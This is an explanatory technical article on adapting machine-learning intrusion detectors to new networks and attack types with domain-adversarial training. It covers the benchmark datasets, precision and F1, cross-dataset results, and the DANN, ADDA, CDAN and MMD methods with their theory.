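# Domain-adversarial adaptation of security classifiers to new attack types

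## Why intrusion detectors fail on new networks and new attacks

Domain-adversarial adaptation is a method of training a classifier on one body of data so that it keeps working on another. In computer security, the classifier is a detector, a program that sorts network traffic or software files into harmless and malicious. Detectors need many labelled examples, which usually come from a different setting than the one the detector will run in, such as a laboratory network or attacks from a year or more ago. The method adds a second neural network, the discriminator, which predicts from the detector's internal features whether an input came from the old data or the new. Training then pushes the detector towards features from which the discriminator can predict no better than chance, in the hope that a rule for separating attacks from harmless traffic in the old data will also work on the new.

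An intrusion detector can fail in deployment because the network differs from the one it was trained on, because attacks have become more or less common, or because nobody had labelled that kind of attack before.

### What a detector reads and what it returns

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that inspects network traffic and flags what looks like an attack. Some systems read raw packets, but most that use machine learning read flows, each a summary record of one exchange between two machines. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes how one common tool, CICFlowMeter, makes these records. The first packet opens the flow and sets which direction counts as forward. A TCP flow, such as a web page visit or login, closes when the connection ends. UDP traffic has no formal ending, so a timeout closes the flow. The tool then computes more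 than 80 numbers for each flow, including its duration, the packets and bytes sent each way, and the average gap between packets. Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2020), in *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, prefer NetFlow, a simpler record format whose fields come mostly from packet headers and are easier to collect on a working network.

A binary classifier labels this row of numbers "benign" or "attack", and a multiclass classifier labels it with an attack type, such as password guessing or denial of service (flooding or tying up a server until it stops responding).

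Signature-based tools such as Snort and Suricata compare traffic with rules for known attacks. They are accurate on those attacks but need constant updating, and they miss attacks for which no rule exists, as Campos (2026) explains in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. Anomaly detectors model ordinary traffic, often from benign examples alone, and flag whatever departs from it. They can in principle catch previously unseen attacks, but they also raise false alarms on rare but harmless behaviour. Supervised classifiers, the main subject here, train on labelled examples of both benign traffic and attacks. They need no handwritten rules, but they learn what an attack looks like only from the examples in their training data.

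### The recorded networks behind the experiments

Companies rarely share recordings of their own traffic because the recordings can expose confidential data, so research relies largely on public datasets from laboratory testbeds. Five of these datasets appear repeatedly in studies.

- NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of data from a 1999 competition, with 41 features per connection and four attack families, according to IEEE's *NSL-KDD*. Its publisher, the University of New Brunswick, concedes that it may not represent real networks well.
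- UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015. UNSW, the University of New South Wales, made it with a commercial traffic generator; it holds about 2.5 million records and nine attack types.
- CICIDS2017 covers five days in July 2017, with simulated office users and a fixed timetable of attacks.
- CIC-2018 is its larger successor on Amazon's cloud, where 50 attacking machines faced 420 machines and 30 servers.
- ToN-IoT comes from a UNSW testbed of internet-connected and industrial devices, with attacks that include ransomware.

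The original versions of intrusion detection datasets describe network flows with different sets of features. UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT, for example, share only seven usable input features. Sarhan and colleagues therefore rebuilt four datasets from the raw packets in one NetFlow format, and much of the later work on moving detectors between networks uses those versions.

### Source, target and three kinds of change

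The source domain is the data with plentiful labels on which the classifier first trains. The target domain is the data it must handle in use, with few labels or none. *Transfer Learning for Security* (Li, Kundu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formal definitions. A domain is a feature space and a probability distribution P(x) over inputs x. A task is a set of labels y and the relation P(y|x) between inputs and labels. Strictly speaking, domain adaptation is the case where the domain changes and the task stays the same. In security problems the task often changes too, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of change.

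When the same attacks run on a different network, the classes stay the same but the distribution of features within each class, P(x|y), changes. CICIDS2017 and CIC-2018 contain attacks generated with largely the same tools, including Patator for guessing passwords and Slowloris for tying up web servers. Slowloris holds connections open by sending incomplete requests at intervals, so its flow features depend partly on how long a particular server lets those connections stay open. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 datasets, treats it as a basic property of the field that an attack with identical parameters will probably produce different traffic on two networks, because their users, layout and internet provider differ.

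Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while each class keeps its own appearance: P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. A company whose traffic is 2% attacks in a quiet month and 18% during a flood has undergone label shift, provided that the attacks themselves look as before. The public datasets differ far more than that. In their NetFlow versions, attacks make up about 4% of UNSW-NB15, 12% of CIC-2018 and 64% of ToN-IoT. (Goldschmidt and Chudá use "label shift" for something else, traffic that counts as benign today and malicious tomorrow.)

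New attack types are classes that appear in the target data but not in the source data. They can emerge on a single network from one day to the next. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, the attackers in CICIDS2017 only guessed passwords on Tuesday, but on Wednesday they ran four denial-of-service tools and exploited Heartbleed, a flaw that leaks a server's memory. A classifier trained on Monday and Tuesday would have no examples of Wednesday's attacks. Attack types can also differ greatly between datasets. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms in Network-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2022) notes that port scans, which probe a machine for open entry points, account for 14% of CICIDS2017 but have no class of their own in CIC-2018.

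Researchers often hide this last problem by merging every attack type into one class called "attack". The task then looks the same in both datasets, although the class contains different attacks. Even a shared name does not guarantee similar attacks. *DI-NIDS* (Layeghy, Baktashmotlagh and Portmann, 2022), which studies adaptation between UNSW-NB15 and CIC-2018, notes that the denial-of-service class in the first and the Slowloris class in the second are completely different types of attack. Most cross-dataset experiments therefore mix all three changes, so a poor score does not show which change caused it.

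### How many target labels there are

Adaptation experiments also differ in how many labels they assume in the target domain. In unsupervised adaptation, the operator can record traffic on the new network but has nobody to mark which flows are attacks. The name is slightly misleading because the source labels are still used. In the setting usually called semi-supervised, an analyst has confirmed some examples of the new attack, perhaps dozens or hundreds. With many target labels, the operator could train directly on the target, and that model's score serves as a ceiling for the other two settings. The baseline that an adaptation method has to beat is the source-only model, which is trained on the source and applied to the target without adaptation.

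The middle setting matters because labelling network traffic is hard. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that even experts struggle to verify what a flow was, detection tools give conflicting results, and not all of an infected machine's traffic is malicious. A crowd of volunteers can label pictures of cats and dogs, but not network traffic.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is nearly useless here because attacks are usually rare. For example, if 200 of 10,000 flows (2%) are attacks, a detector might raise 250 alarms, of which 150 are real attacks and 100 are false alarms. It would miss the remaining 50 attacks.

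Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 150 of 250, or 0.60. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches: 150 of 200, or 0.75. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which here comes to 0.67. Accuracy counts every correct verdict, including the 9,700 benign flows that raised no alarm, and comes to 98.5%. A detector that never raises an alarm at all would score 98%. Its F1 would be zero, and this is why Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, prefer F1 to accuracy under realistic class shares.

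F1 also depends on the share of attacks in the traffic, which is a weakness in any comparison across datasets. If 18% of flows are attacks, the same detector, with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms per benign flow, catches 1,350 of 1,800 attacks and raises about 84 false alarms. Its precision rises to 0.94 and its F1 to 0.83. Goldschmidt and Chudá show the same effect with one attack per hundred benign flows, where a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign traffic produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones.

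When most flows are attacks, a detector that flags everything gets a misleadingly high F1 score. If a is the share of attacks, flagging every flow gives a recall of 1, a precision of a, and an F1 of 2a/(1+a). The F1 is 0.04 when 2% of flows are attacks and 0.78 when 64% are.

### How much detection is lost

Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, ran the best-known measurement of unadapted detectors. They used the NetFlow versions of CIC-2018, ToN-IoT, UNSW-NB15 and a fourth dataset, BoT-IoT, which consists almost entirely of attacks. All four have the same 43 features. They drew a million flows from each, merged the attack types into one class, trained four kinds of supervised classifier with default settings, and tested each trained model on all four datasets. The table gives the F1 scores, in per cent, for the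 Random Forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The last row gives the F1 score for flagging every flow as an attack, calculated from the class shares with attack as the positive class.

| Trained on | Tested on BoT-IoT | Tested on CIC-2018 | Tested on ToN-IoT | Tested on UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | 99.82 | 22.32 | 85.50 | 4.90 |
| CIC-2018 | 12.91 | 95.44 | 30.28 | 0.84 |
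| ToN-IoT | 46.75 | 4.50 | 77.33 | 0.25 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 7.61 | 7.70 | 0.00 | 92.17 |
| (flag every flow) | 99.8 | 21.4 | 78.0 | 7.6 |

The Random Forest trained on CIC-2018 scored 95.44% on that dataset but 0.84% on UNSW-NB15. Given the share of attacks in UNSW-NB15, that score means the model caught at most about a tenth of them, regardless of how many false alarms it raised. Across the four supervised models and all twelve pairs of different datasets, scores fell by an average of 56 percentage points.

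The near-perfect score within BoT-IoT and the score within ToN-IoT are no better than the bottom row, which comes from flagging everything. Models trained on BoT-IoT also score close to the bottom row on CIC-2018. Layeghy and Portmann stress an asymmetry. Their Extra Tree model, a relative of the Random Forest, reached 94.83% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, but 4.90% in the opposite direction. They attribute this to how the features are distributed, which is probably part of it, but a detector that raises too many alarms will always look good on BoT-IoT and bad on UNSW-NB15.

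Layeghy and Portmann conclude that anomaly detectors, which train on benign traffic alone, generalise better, because the three they tested lost only 28 points on average when they changed network. But the test data was rebalanced to half attacks and half benign traffic, where flagging everything scores 67%. One of the three, a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the benign examples, scored below 67% on two of the four datasets even when it was trained and tested on the same one. Such low starting scores leave less room to fall, which may partly explain the small average drop.

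More recently, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) also found that classifiers transfer poorly between datasets. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, they tested three classifiers within and across UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. Their Random Forest had an accuracy of 95% and 99.8% when trained and tested on the same dataset, but under 40% when trained on either dataset and tested on the other. Part of that drop may come from the features, since the cross-dataset models used only the seven that the datasets share, while the same-dataset models used the full set. One classifier, a logistic regression, had an F1 of 0.88 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on ToN-IoT, but it had flagged nearly every flow as an attack. It caught 99.8% of the attacks at a precision of 78%, and the reported scores imply that about 78% of the test flows were attacks.

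Campos tested CICIDS2017 and CIC-2018, the pair of datasets that comes closest to differing only in network, although their class proportions also differ. On a random split of CICIDS2017, a Random Forest had an F1 of 0.997. It scored 0.776 when trained on CICIDS2017 and tested on CIC-2018, and 0.459 the other way around. Random splits inflate scores because one attack produces thousands of nearly identical flows, and some land in both the training and the test set. Campos therefore also held out whole attack campaigns, or whole days where the data did not mark campaigns. The best Random Forest then scored 0.519 within CICIDS2017 and 0.767 within CIC-2018, close to the cross-dataset scores. Campos interprets the cross-dataset results as a sign of poor transfer, but the similar within-dataset scores suggest that much of the loss already occurs when a detector is tested on a campaign it did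 not train on, even on the same network.

Layeghy and Portmann used SHAP, which measures how much each feature pushed a verdict one way or the other, to investigate why classifiers that separate attacks well in one traffic recording do so badly in another. Several of the models detected attacks with a rule based on only one or a few features. The Extra Tree model trained on BoT-IoT and tested on ToN-IoT used only the packets' maximum "time to live", a counter that drops at every router, and classified high values as attacks and low values as benign. Such a threshold can work on another network by luck, but it has little to do with what makes traffic malicious.

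Campos found a similar case in CIC-2018, where models detected cross-site scripting surprisingly well. This attack plants hostile code in a web page, and the evidence for it is normally in the message contents, which flow records leave out. Campos suspects that the classifiers had learned accidental traces of how the testbed produced the attack, in packet timing or flow length, and would miss real attacks. Such traces also tend to reveal which recording a flow came from, so a discriminator could use them to tell source from target.

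## How domain-adversarial training works

Domain-adversarial training relies on the fact that some accidental traces both mislead a detector and identify a recording. The discriminator learns to pick out such traces from the data, so nobody has to list them in advance.

### From generating data to matching features

The method borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way to produce artificial data such as images. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample. The discriminator D receives either a real sample x or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training pulls one quantity in two directions:

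min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E is the average over samples and log is the natural logarithm. The sum is high when D gives real samples a high probability and generated samples a low one. Updates to D raise the sum and updates to G lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated samples at x. This output is 1/2 everywhere when the two distributions are identical.

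Like a GAN, domain-adversarial training trains a discriminator against a second network, but that network is a feature extractor instead of a generator. Source data takes the place of the GAN's real data, and target data, which is also real, takes the place of the generated data. The extractor receives a flow record rather than noise and outputs a short list of numbers, the features. The discriminator reads those features and outputs the probability that the record came from the source. Many security papers still call the extractor "the generator", although it doesn't synthesise traffic. Researchers also use ordinary GANs in security to add artificial attack records to a training set, whereas adaptation only produces new features for existing records.

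The formula for the best discriminator in a GAN also applies here, with source and target densities in place of real and generated ones. If the best discriminator outputs 0.1 for a network flow, features like that flow's are about nine times as common in the target as in the source.

### Three networks and their losses

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) describes the standard version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). It has a feature extractor F, a label classifier C that predicts the class from the features, and a discriminator D that predicts the domain from the same features.

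These networks can be tiny when the inputs are flow records. In DI-NIDS, an intrusion detector by Layeghy and colleagues, the extractor has two hidden layers of ten units and outputs ten numbers. The classifier is a single layer that maps those ten numbers to two classes, and the discriminator has one hidden layer of ten units. Ganin and colleagues used a discriminator with two layers of 1,024 units for most of their image experiments, and they acknowledge that this choice was arbitrary.

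Each network has its own loss, a number that training reduces. Writing f for the features F(x) and D(f) for the predicted probability of "source", the losses are:

- Label loss: L_c = −log(probability that C gives the correct class), averaged over the labelled samples.
- Discriminator loss: L_d = −log D(f), averaged over source samples, plus −log(1 − D(f)), averaged over target samples.
- Adversarial loss for the extractor: L_g = −log(1 − D(f)), averaged over source samples, plus −log D(f), averaged over target samples.

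The adversarial loss L_g is the discriminator loss L_d with the domain labels swapped, so source samples are labelled as target and target samples as source. The classifier minimises the classification loss L_c, and the discriminator minimises L_d. The extractor minimises L_c + λL_g, where λ sets the importance of domain invariance relative to correct classification.

Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) use this form in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* to adapt a malware detector to newer samples. Their label loss includes a few labelled target samples, with a separate weight. Without target labels, the label loss covers only the source. Some versions drop the source half of L_g, including an intrusion detector by Singla and colleagues. The security survey by Li and colleagues presents that detector's losses beside the GAN objective.

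The label loss is necessary because the adversarial loss alone has a useless solution. If the extractor output the same ten numbers for every flow, no discriminator or classifier could do better than chance.

Ganin and colleagues demonstrate the two losses together on a toy problem. The source data form two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class. The target data are 300 unlabelled points from the same crescents, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source classes but misclassified part of the target. With the adversarial term added, the same network classified every point in both domains correctly. Most hidden units in the ordinary network had roughly captured the angle of rotation, which is what distinguishes the domains. Adversarial training kept such units from forming.

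### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle on small batches of data. In the malware detector of Li and colleagues, the cycle runs as follows.

1. The program draws a batch with samples from both domains. (Ganin and colleagues used 128 images, half from each.)
2. The extractor computes features for the whole batch. The classifier predicts classes for the labelled samples, and the discriminator predicts a domain for every sample.
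3. With the discriminator's weights frozen, the extractor's weights change to reduce L_c + λL_g, and the classifier's weights change to reduce L_c.
4. With the extractor and classifier frozen, the discriminator's weights change to reduce L_d.

Step 3 freezes the discriminator's weights, but the gradient, which indicates how each weight should change to lower the loss, still passes backwards through the discriminator to the extractor. It carries the information about which features reveal the domain. If the discriminator's weights were also updated, the easiest way to reduce L_g would be to make the discriminator give wrong answers, and the features would not need to change.

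Goodfellow and colleagues update the discriminator first and allow several discriminator steps for each generator step, though they used one in their experiments. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator step would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. With too few updates, the feature extractor trains against an outdated estimate of how the domains differ.

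Once training ends, the discriminator is no longer needed. A new flow goes through the extractor and the classifier, just as in an ordinary detector.

### Gradient reversal and inverted labels

Ganin and colleagues train the extractor to minimise L_c − λL_d, which directly increases the discriminator's loss, instead of using inverted labels. To do this in a single pass, they put a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator, an idea Ganin and Lempitsky had published in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The discriminator therefore learns from the ordinary gradient, while the extractor learns from the reversed one and makes the discriminator's task harder. Without the sign change, the extractor would help the discriminator, and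 the two domains' features would move further apart.

A reversal layer is convenient because any standard training program can then run adversarial training as one ordinary update, with no alternating or freezing. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced a related method that compares two classifiers instead of using a discriminator. The method originally needed three training steps per batch, but with a reversal layer it needed one and performed at the same level on a task of labelling every pixel in an image.

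Both forms push the features in the same direction, but with different strength. If the discriminator gives a target flow a probability of 0.1 of being source, it is nearly right, so its loss is only −log(1 − 0.1) = 0.105. The extractor's loss with inverted labels is −log 0.1 = 2.303. If the features change until the discriminator outputs 0.5, both losses are 0.693.

The extractor's updates depend on the slope of its loss. The discriminator's last layer computes a raw score a and turns it into a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). With gradient reversal and λ = 1, the extractor minimises log(1 − D), whose slope with respect to a is −D. With inverted labels, it minimises −log D, whose slope is −(1 − D). At D = 0.1, the slopes are −0.1 and −0.9. Backpropagation from the score to the extractor's weights is the same in both cases, so inverted labels make the gradient for every extractor weight nine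 times as large.

| D for a target flow | Discriminator loss | Extractor loss (inverted labels) | Push with gradient reversal | Push with inverted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 2.303 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Suppose the discriminator stays fixed and each update moves the score by exactly the push in the table. With inverted labels, a probability that starts at 0.1 rises to 0.21 after one update and passes 0.5 after three. With gradient reversal, it rises to only 0.11 after one update and takes eleven to pass 0.5. A larger λ does not fix this slow start, because it multiplies the push on every sample by the same factor, including samples that already look like source traffic and need no push.

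The problem is worst at the start of training, when the domains differ most and the discriminator soon becomes confident. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed it in GANs and recommended the second form, which has the same end point but much stronger early gradients. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the fix as flipping the target of the loss instead of its sign. According to *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), the experiments in the original GAN paper already used the flipped target. Ganin and colleagues note that the fix also applies directly to their method. The fix matters for network traffic because a single field, such as time to live, can identify the recording, so a discriminator may quickly reach outputs near 0.01.

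Another weakness of gradient reversal is that a single outlier can produce a gradient so large that training becomes unstable, as *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a speech synthesis study, notes. The usual remedy is to cap the size of the gradient.

Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) warn in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* that inverted labels lead to oscillation when both distributions move, as they do when source and target share an extractor. The loss rewards the extractor for making target features look like source features and source features look like target features. If the two sets simply swap places, the discriminator only has to reverse its answers, and the cycle repeats. The malware detector of Li and colleagues could in principle have this problem, since it combines inverted labels with a shared extractor.

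Domain confusion, an earlier loss from Tzeng's group, avoids the swap by training the extractor to bring the discriminator's output D to 0.5. The loss gradient at the discriminator's logit has magnitude 0.4 when D = 0.1 and zero when D = 0.5. In the 2017 comparison on three digit-image tasks, domain confusion was more accurate than gradient reversal on one task and less accurate on two.

### Choosing the weight on the adversarial term

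If λ is zero, the method reduces to the source-only model. If λ is slightly above zero, the features can keep most of the traces that identify the recording, and the classifier can still use them. If λ is too large, the extractor discards information that the classifier needs, because removing it lowers the adversarial loss more than it raises the label loss.

Rare attacks make the feature extractor more likely to discard useful features, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the only features that separate attacks from benign traffic also reveal the domain completely. If the extractor keeps them, the label loss L_c and the domain loss L_d can both fall to zero, and so does the reversal objective L_c − λL_d. If it discards everything, the discriminator outputs 0.5 and L_d is 2 × 0.693 = 1.386. The classifier can then do no better than predict the same probabilities for every flow, which gives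 an L_c of 0.693 when half the source flows are attacks but only 0.098 when 2% are. Discarding everything therefore gives the lower objective once λ exceeds 0.5 in the balanced case or 0.07 in the rare-attack case. Features that are both informative and common to the two domains would give a lower objective than either option, but the domains may not share any. Balancing the classes in each source batch raises the threshold back to 0.5.

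The weight λ usually starts at zero and increases during training. Ganin and colleagues set λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p runs from 0 to 1 during training, so the weight reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. The low initial weight keeps the extractor from following a discriminator that has learned little, while the discriminator trains at full strength from the start. Ganin and colleagues did not tune this schedule, and many later papers copied it.

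No final weight on the adversarial loss suits every problem. In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) tried seven weights from 0.1 to 2 for a related penalty on two image tasks. As the weight increased, accuracy on the target domain rose and then fell. They could measure this because the benchmark has target labels, which an operator adapting a classifier to a new network may not have.

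Without target labels, the obvious ways to choose the weight of the adversarial penalty are misleading. Choosing it by accuracy on held-out source data usually gives a weight near zero, since the penalty can only make the source harder to fit. Choosing it to maximise the discriminator's error gives a weight so large that the features carry no information. Long and colleagues chose the weight using both the source classifier's error and the error of a classifier that separates the domains. This favours overlap between source and target, but it does not check whether source attacks overlap with target attacks.

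Ganin and colleagues used a more elaborate test called reverse validation in their smaller experiments. They adapted a model from source to target and used it to label the target data. They then adapted a second model in the opposite direction, with the self-labelled target data as the new source and the original source data, without its labels, as the new target. They measured how well this reverse model classified held-out source samples, whose true labels they knew. If the first model labelled the target data at random, the reverse model would do badly.

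The test has two gaps that matter for intrusion detection. If the forward model consistently matches the source's attacks to a group of benign target flows, the backward run can repeat the wrong match and undo it, hiding the error. The final score also covers only attack types in the source, so it does not measure how well the model detects a new type. The test also takes a lot of computation, since every candidate weight needs two full training runs. For their larger image experiments, Ganin and colleagues skipped the search and used the fixed schedule.

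If an analyst has confirmed some target labels, a few of them can be used to choose λ. Those labels are then unavailable for training, and a choice based on ten or twenty flows will be noisy.

### A separate encoder for the target

Adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), which Tzeng and colleagues propose in the same paper, gives each domain its own feature extractor, called an encoder. The first stage of training fits a source encoder and a classifier to the labelled source data, with no adversarial term. The second stage freezes both, copies the source encoder's weights into a new target encoder, and trains the target encoder against a discriminator with inverted labels. After training, target inputs pass through the target encoder and then the source classifier.

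Only the target features change in the second stage, so the two domains cannot swap places. An ordinary GAN likewise keeps the real data fixed. Unlike a shared extractor, which uses the same weights for both domains, the target encoder can also process its inputs differently from the source encoder. This may help when the same attack produces different timings on the two networks.

Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge that the target encoder could quickly reach a degenerate solution because no label loss constrains it. They rely on its starting weights, copied from the source encoder, to keep it near a sensible solution. If the domains are far apart, those weights are a poor starting point, and the encoder can match the source features overall while placing attacks where benign traffic should be.

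ADDA beat gradient reversal on all three digit tasks. Its accuracy was 89% against 77% when adapting from one set of handwritten digits (MNIST) to another (USPS), and 90% against 73% in the other direction. The gap was only two points, 76% against 74%, when adapting from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits. ADDA changes both the loss and the weight sharing, so these results do not show which change helped.

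### Adding the predicted class to the discriminator's input

A plain discriminator receives only features, not the classifier's predicted class, so source and target features can overlap as a whole even when the features of individual classes do not overlap across the two domains. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao et al., 2017) proposed the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN), whose discriminator also receives the classifier's class probabilities.

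CDAN multiplies every feature by every class probability and gives the products to the discriminator. If the features of a flow are (2, 5) and the classifier gives 0.9 for "attack" and 0.1 for "benign", the discriminator receives (1.8, 4.5) in the slots for attacks and (0.2, 0.5) in the slots for benign traffic. Each class has its own copy of the features, scaled by how probable that class is, so the discriminator can compare source attacks with target attacks. Appending the probabilities to the features, as (2, 5, 0.9, 0.1), would give the discriminator the same information in a form that is harder to use. This did not work well when Long and colleagues tried it on two image tasks.

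The product grows quickly with the number of classes. When it exceeds 4,096 numbers, CDAN replaces it with a fixed random projection to a smaller size. For a detector like DI-NIDS, with ten features and two classes, the product has only 20 numbers, so flow-based detectors will rarely need the projection.

A refinement called CDAN+E gives more weight in the adversarial term to samples that the classifier is confident about. Each sample's weight is 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of its class probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. CDAN+E was designed for problems with many classes. With 31 classes, the weight ranges from 1.03 when all classes are equally likely to nearly 2 for a confident prediction. With two classes it cannot fall below 1.5, so the refinement makes little difference for a detector that only separates attacks from benign traffic.

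CDAN depends on the classifier's own predictions for the target data, which are least reliable where adaptation is most needed. Even so, *IDAL* (2025) builds on it for natural images, and *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies it to sound recordings from different devices.

### Matching without a discriminator

The deep adaptation network (DAN), from the 2015 paper by Long and colleagues, replaces the discriminator with a formula for the distance between two sets of features, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The formula relies on a similarity function, or kernel, such as k(u, v) = e^(−‖u−v‖²/γ). This is 1 for identical feature vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width γ. The squared discrepancy is

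MMD² = (average similarity within the source) + (average similarity within the target) − 2 × (average similarity across domains).

Suppose γ = 1, every source sample has the single feature value 0 and every target sample has the value 2. The average kernel value is 1 within each domain and e^(−4) = 0.018 across domains, so the squared MMD is 1.96. If the target samples move to 0.5, the average across domains rises to 0.78 and the squared MMD falls to 0.44. With a suitable kernel, the squared MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The extractor minimises the label loss plus λ times the squared MMD, so there is no second network to keep in balance with it.

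The kernel width γ causes some of the same problems as the discriminator. If γ is much smaller than the gap between the domains, the similarity across them is practically zero and hardly changes when the features move, so the gradient vanishes here too. DAN therefore mixes 33 kernels, with widths from 1/256 to 256 times a typical squared distance in the data, and weights them to best expose the remaining difference between the domains. Long and colleagues describe this as a minimax problem too, but the maximising side adjusts only a few mixing weights.

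DAN also matches features at the last three layers of the network instead of one, on the grounds that later layers become more specific to the training data. It is a useful control because it has the same goal as DANN but no discriminator. Li and colleagues include it as a control in their malware experiments, with the same extractor and classifier as in their own method.

### Early results on images

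Researchers developed all these methods on images, mostly between 2014 and 2018. The scores are out of date, but they still show where the methods improved accuracy and where they did not. Office-31, the most common benchmark, has 4,652 pictures of 31 kinds of object from Amazon's website, webcams and digital cameras. The table gives the average accuracy over the six possible transfers between these three sources, which the CDAN paper reports for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

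| Method | Average target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Source-only model | 76.1 |
| DAN | 80.4 |
| DANN (gradient reversal) | 82.2 |
| ADDA | 82.9 |
| CDAN | 86.6 |
| CDAN+E | 87.7 |

The gains come almost entirely from the harder transfers. CDAN+E raised accuracy from 68.4% to 94.1% on the transfer from Amazon to webcam pictures. The source-only model already scored 97% to 99% between webcam and digital camera pictures, and ADDA scored slightly below it in both directions. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, an advantage that a small network trained only on flow records lacks.

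Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on Amazon product reviews, which are somewhat closer to flow records because each review was represented as a row of 5,000 numbers for its words and word pairs. They trained on reviews of one kind of product and predicted whether reviews of another kind were favourable. Across twelve such transfers with a small network, DANN beat the same network without adaptation nine times, tied once and lost twice. Its largest gain was 2.2 percentage points.

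Their gains on digits were larger but uneven. Adaptation raised accuracy from 52% to 77% when the target was handwritten digits blended into colour photographs, and from 55% to 74% when the model moved from house numbers to handwritten digits. Moving from handwritten digits to house numbers, it did not improve on the source-only accuracy of about 25%. Ganin and colleagues suggest that the two directions differed because, before adaptation, a network trained on the varied house numbers already mixed the two domains' features to some extent, whereas one trained on plain handwritten digits kept them far apart.

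Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some classes falls. Tzeng and colleagues used ADDA to adapt an object classifier from colour images to depth images, which raised overall accuracy from 13.9% to 21.1%. A model trained on labelled depth images reached 46.8%. Accuracy on counters rose from 2.9% to 44.7%, but it fell on pillows and nightstands, and three of the 19 classes had no correct predictions before or after adaptation.

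## What matching the features can and cannot guarantee

In Tzeng and colleagues' depth-image experiment, accuracy fell on pillows and nightstands, but the discriminator could not detect this because it receives no class labels. Theoretical results show how large such undetected losses can become and which extra assumptions rule them out.

### The error bound behind the method

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound that most adversarial methods cite as their justification. It holds for every classifier h in a fixed family, such as all networks of one design:

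target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + J

The full version adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow. Error means the share of wrong verdicts. The divergence d compares how often two classifiers from the family disagree on source data and on target data; it is twice the largest gap between those rates that any pair can produce. J is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. (The paper calls it λ, which in domain-adversarial training usually means the adversarial weight.)

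An example shows why the bound holds. Suppose h misjudges 1% of source flows, and the best joint classifier misjudges 2% of source flows and 3% of target flows, so J is 5%. The two can disagree on at most 3% of source flows, because one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. If ½d is 10 percentage points, they disagree on at most 3% + 10% = 13% of target flows. On the target, h can be wrong only where the joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. So h misjudges at most 3% + 13% = 16% of target flows, which equals the bound of 1% + 10% + 5%.

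The bound is useful because estimating the divergence requires no attack labels. One can estimate it by training a classifier to separate source from target. Ganin and colleagues use the estimate 2(1 − 2e), where e is that classifier's error, so an error of 10% gives 1.6 and random guessing gives 0. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this is only a lower bound on d, because a better classifier might separate the domains where the trained one fails, so a discriminator at chance may simply be weak. The bound is also too loose to forecast error rates. In Ben-David and colleagues' experiments on product reviews, the estimated distance from books or DVDs to clothing was alone well above one half.

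Adversarial training reduces the first two terms, because the label loss lowers the source error and the adversarial loss lowers the divergence. Training does not measure J, and Ben-David and colleagues say that estimating it takes target labels. They add that anyone with enough of these labels would have no need to adapt a source classifier. They ignored J for the product reviews, since a classifier that gives positive words positive weight should work for every product. It is much less safe to assume that a single rule can catch both last year's password guessing and this year's denial of service.

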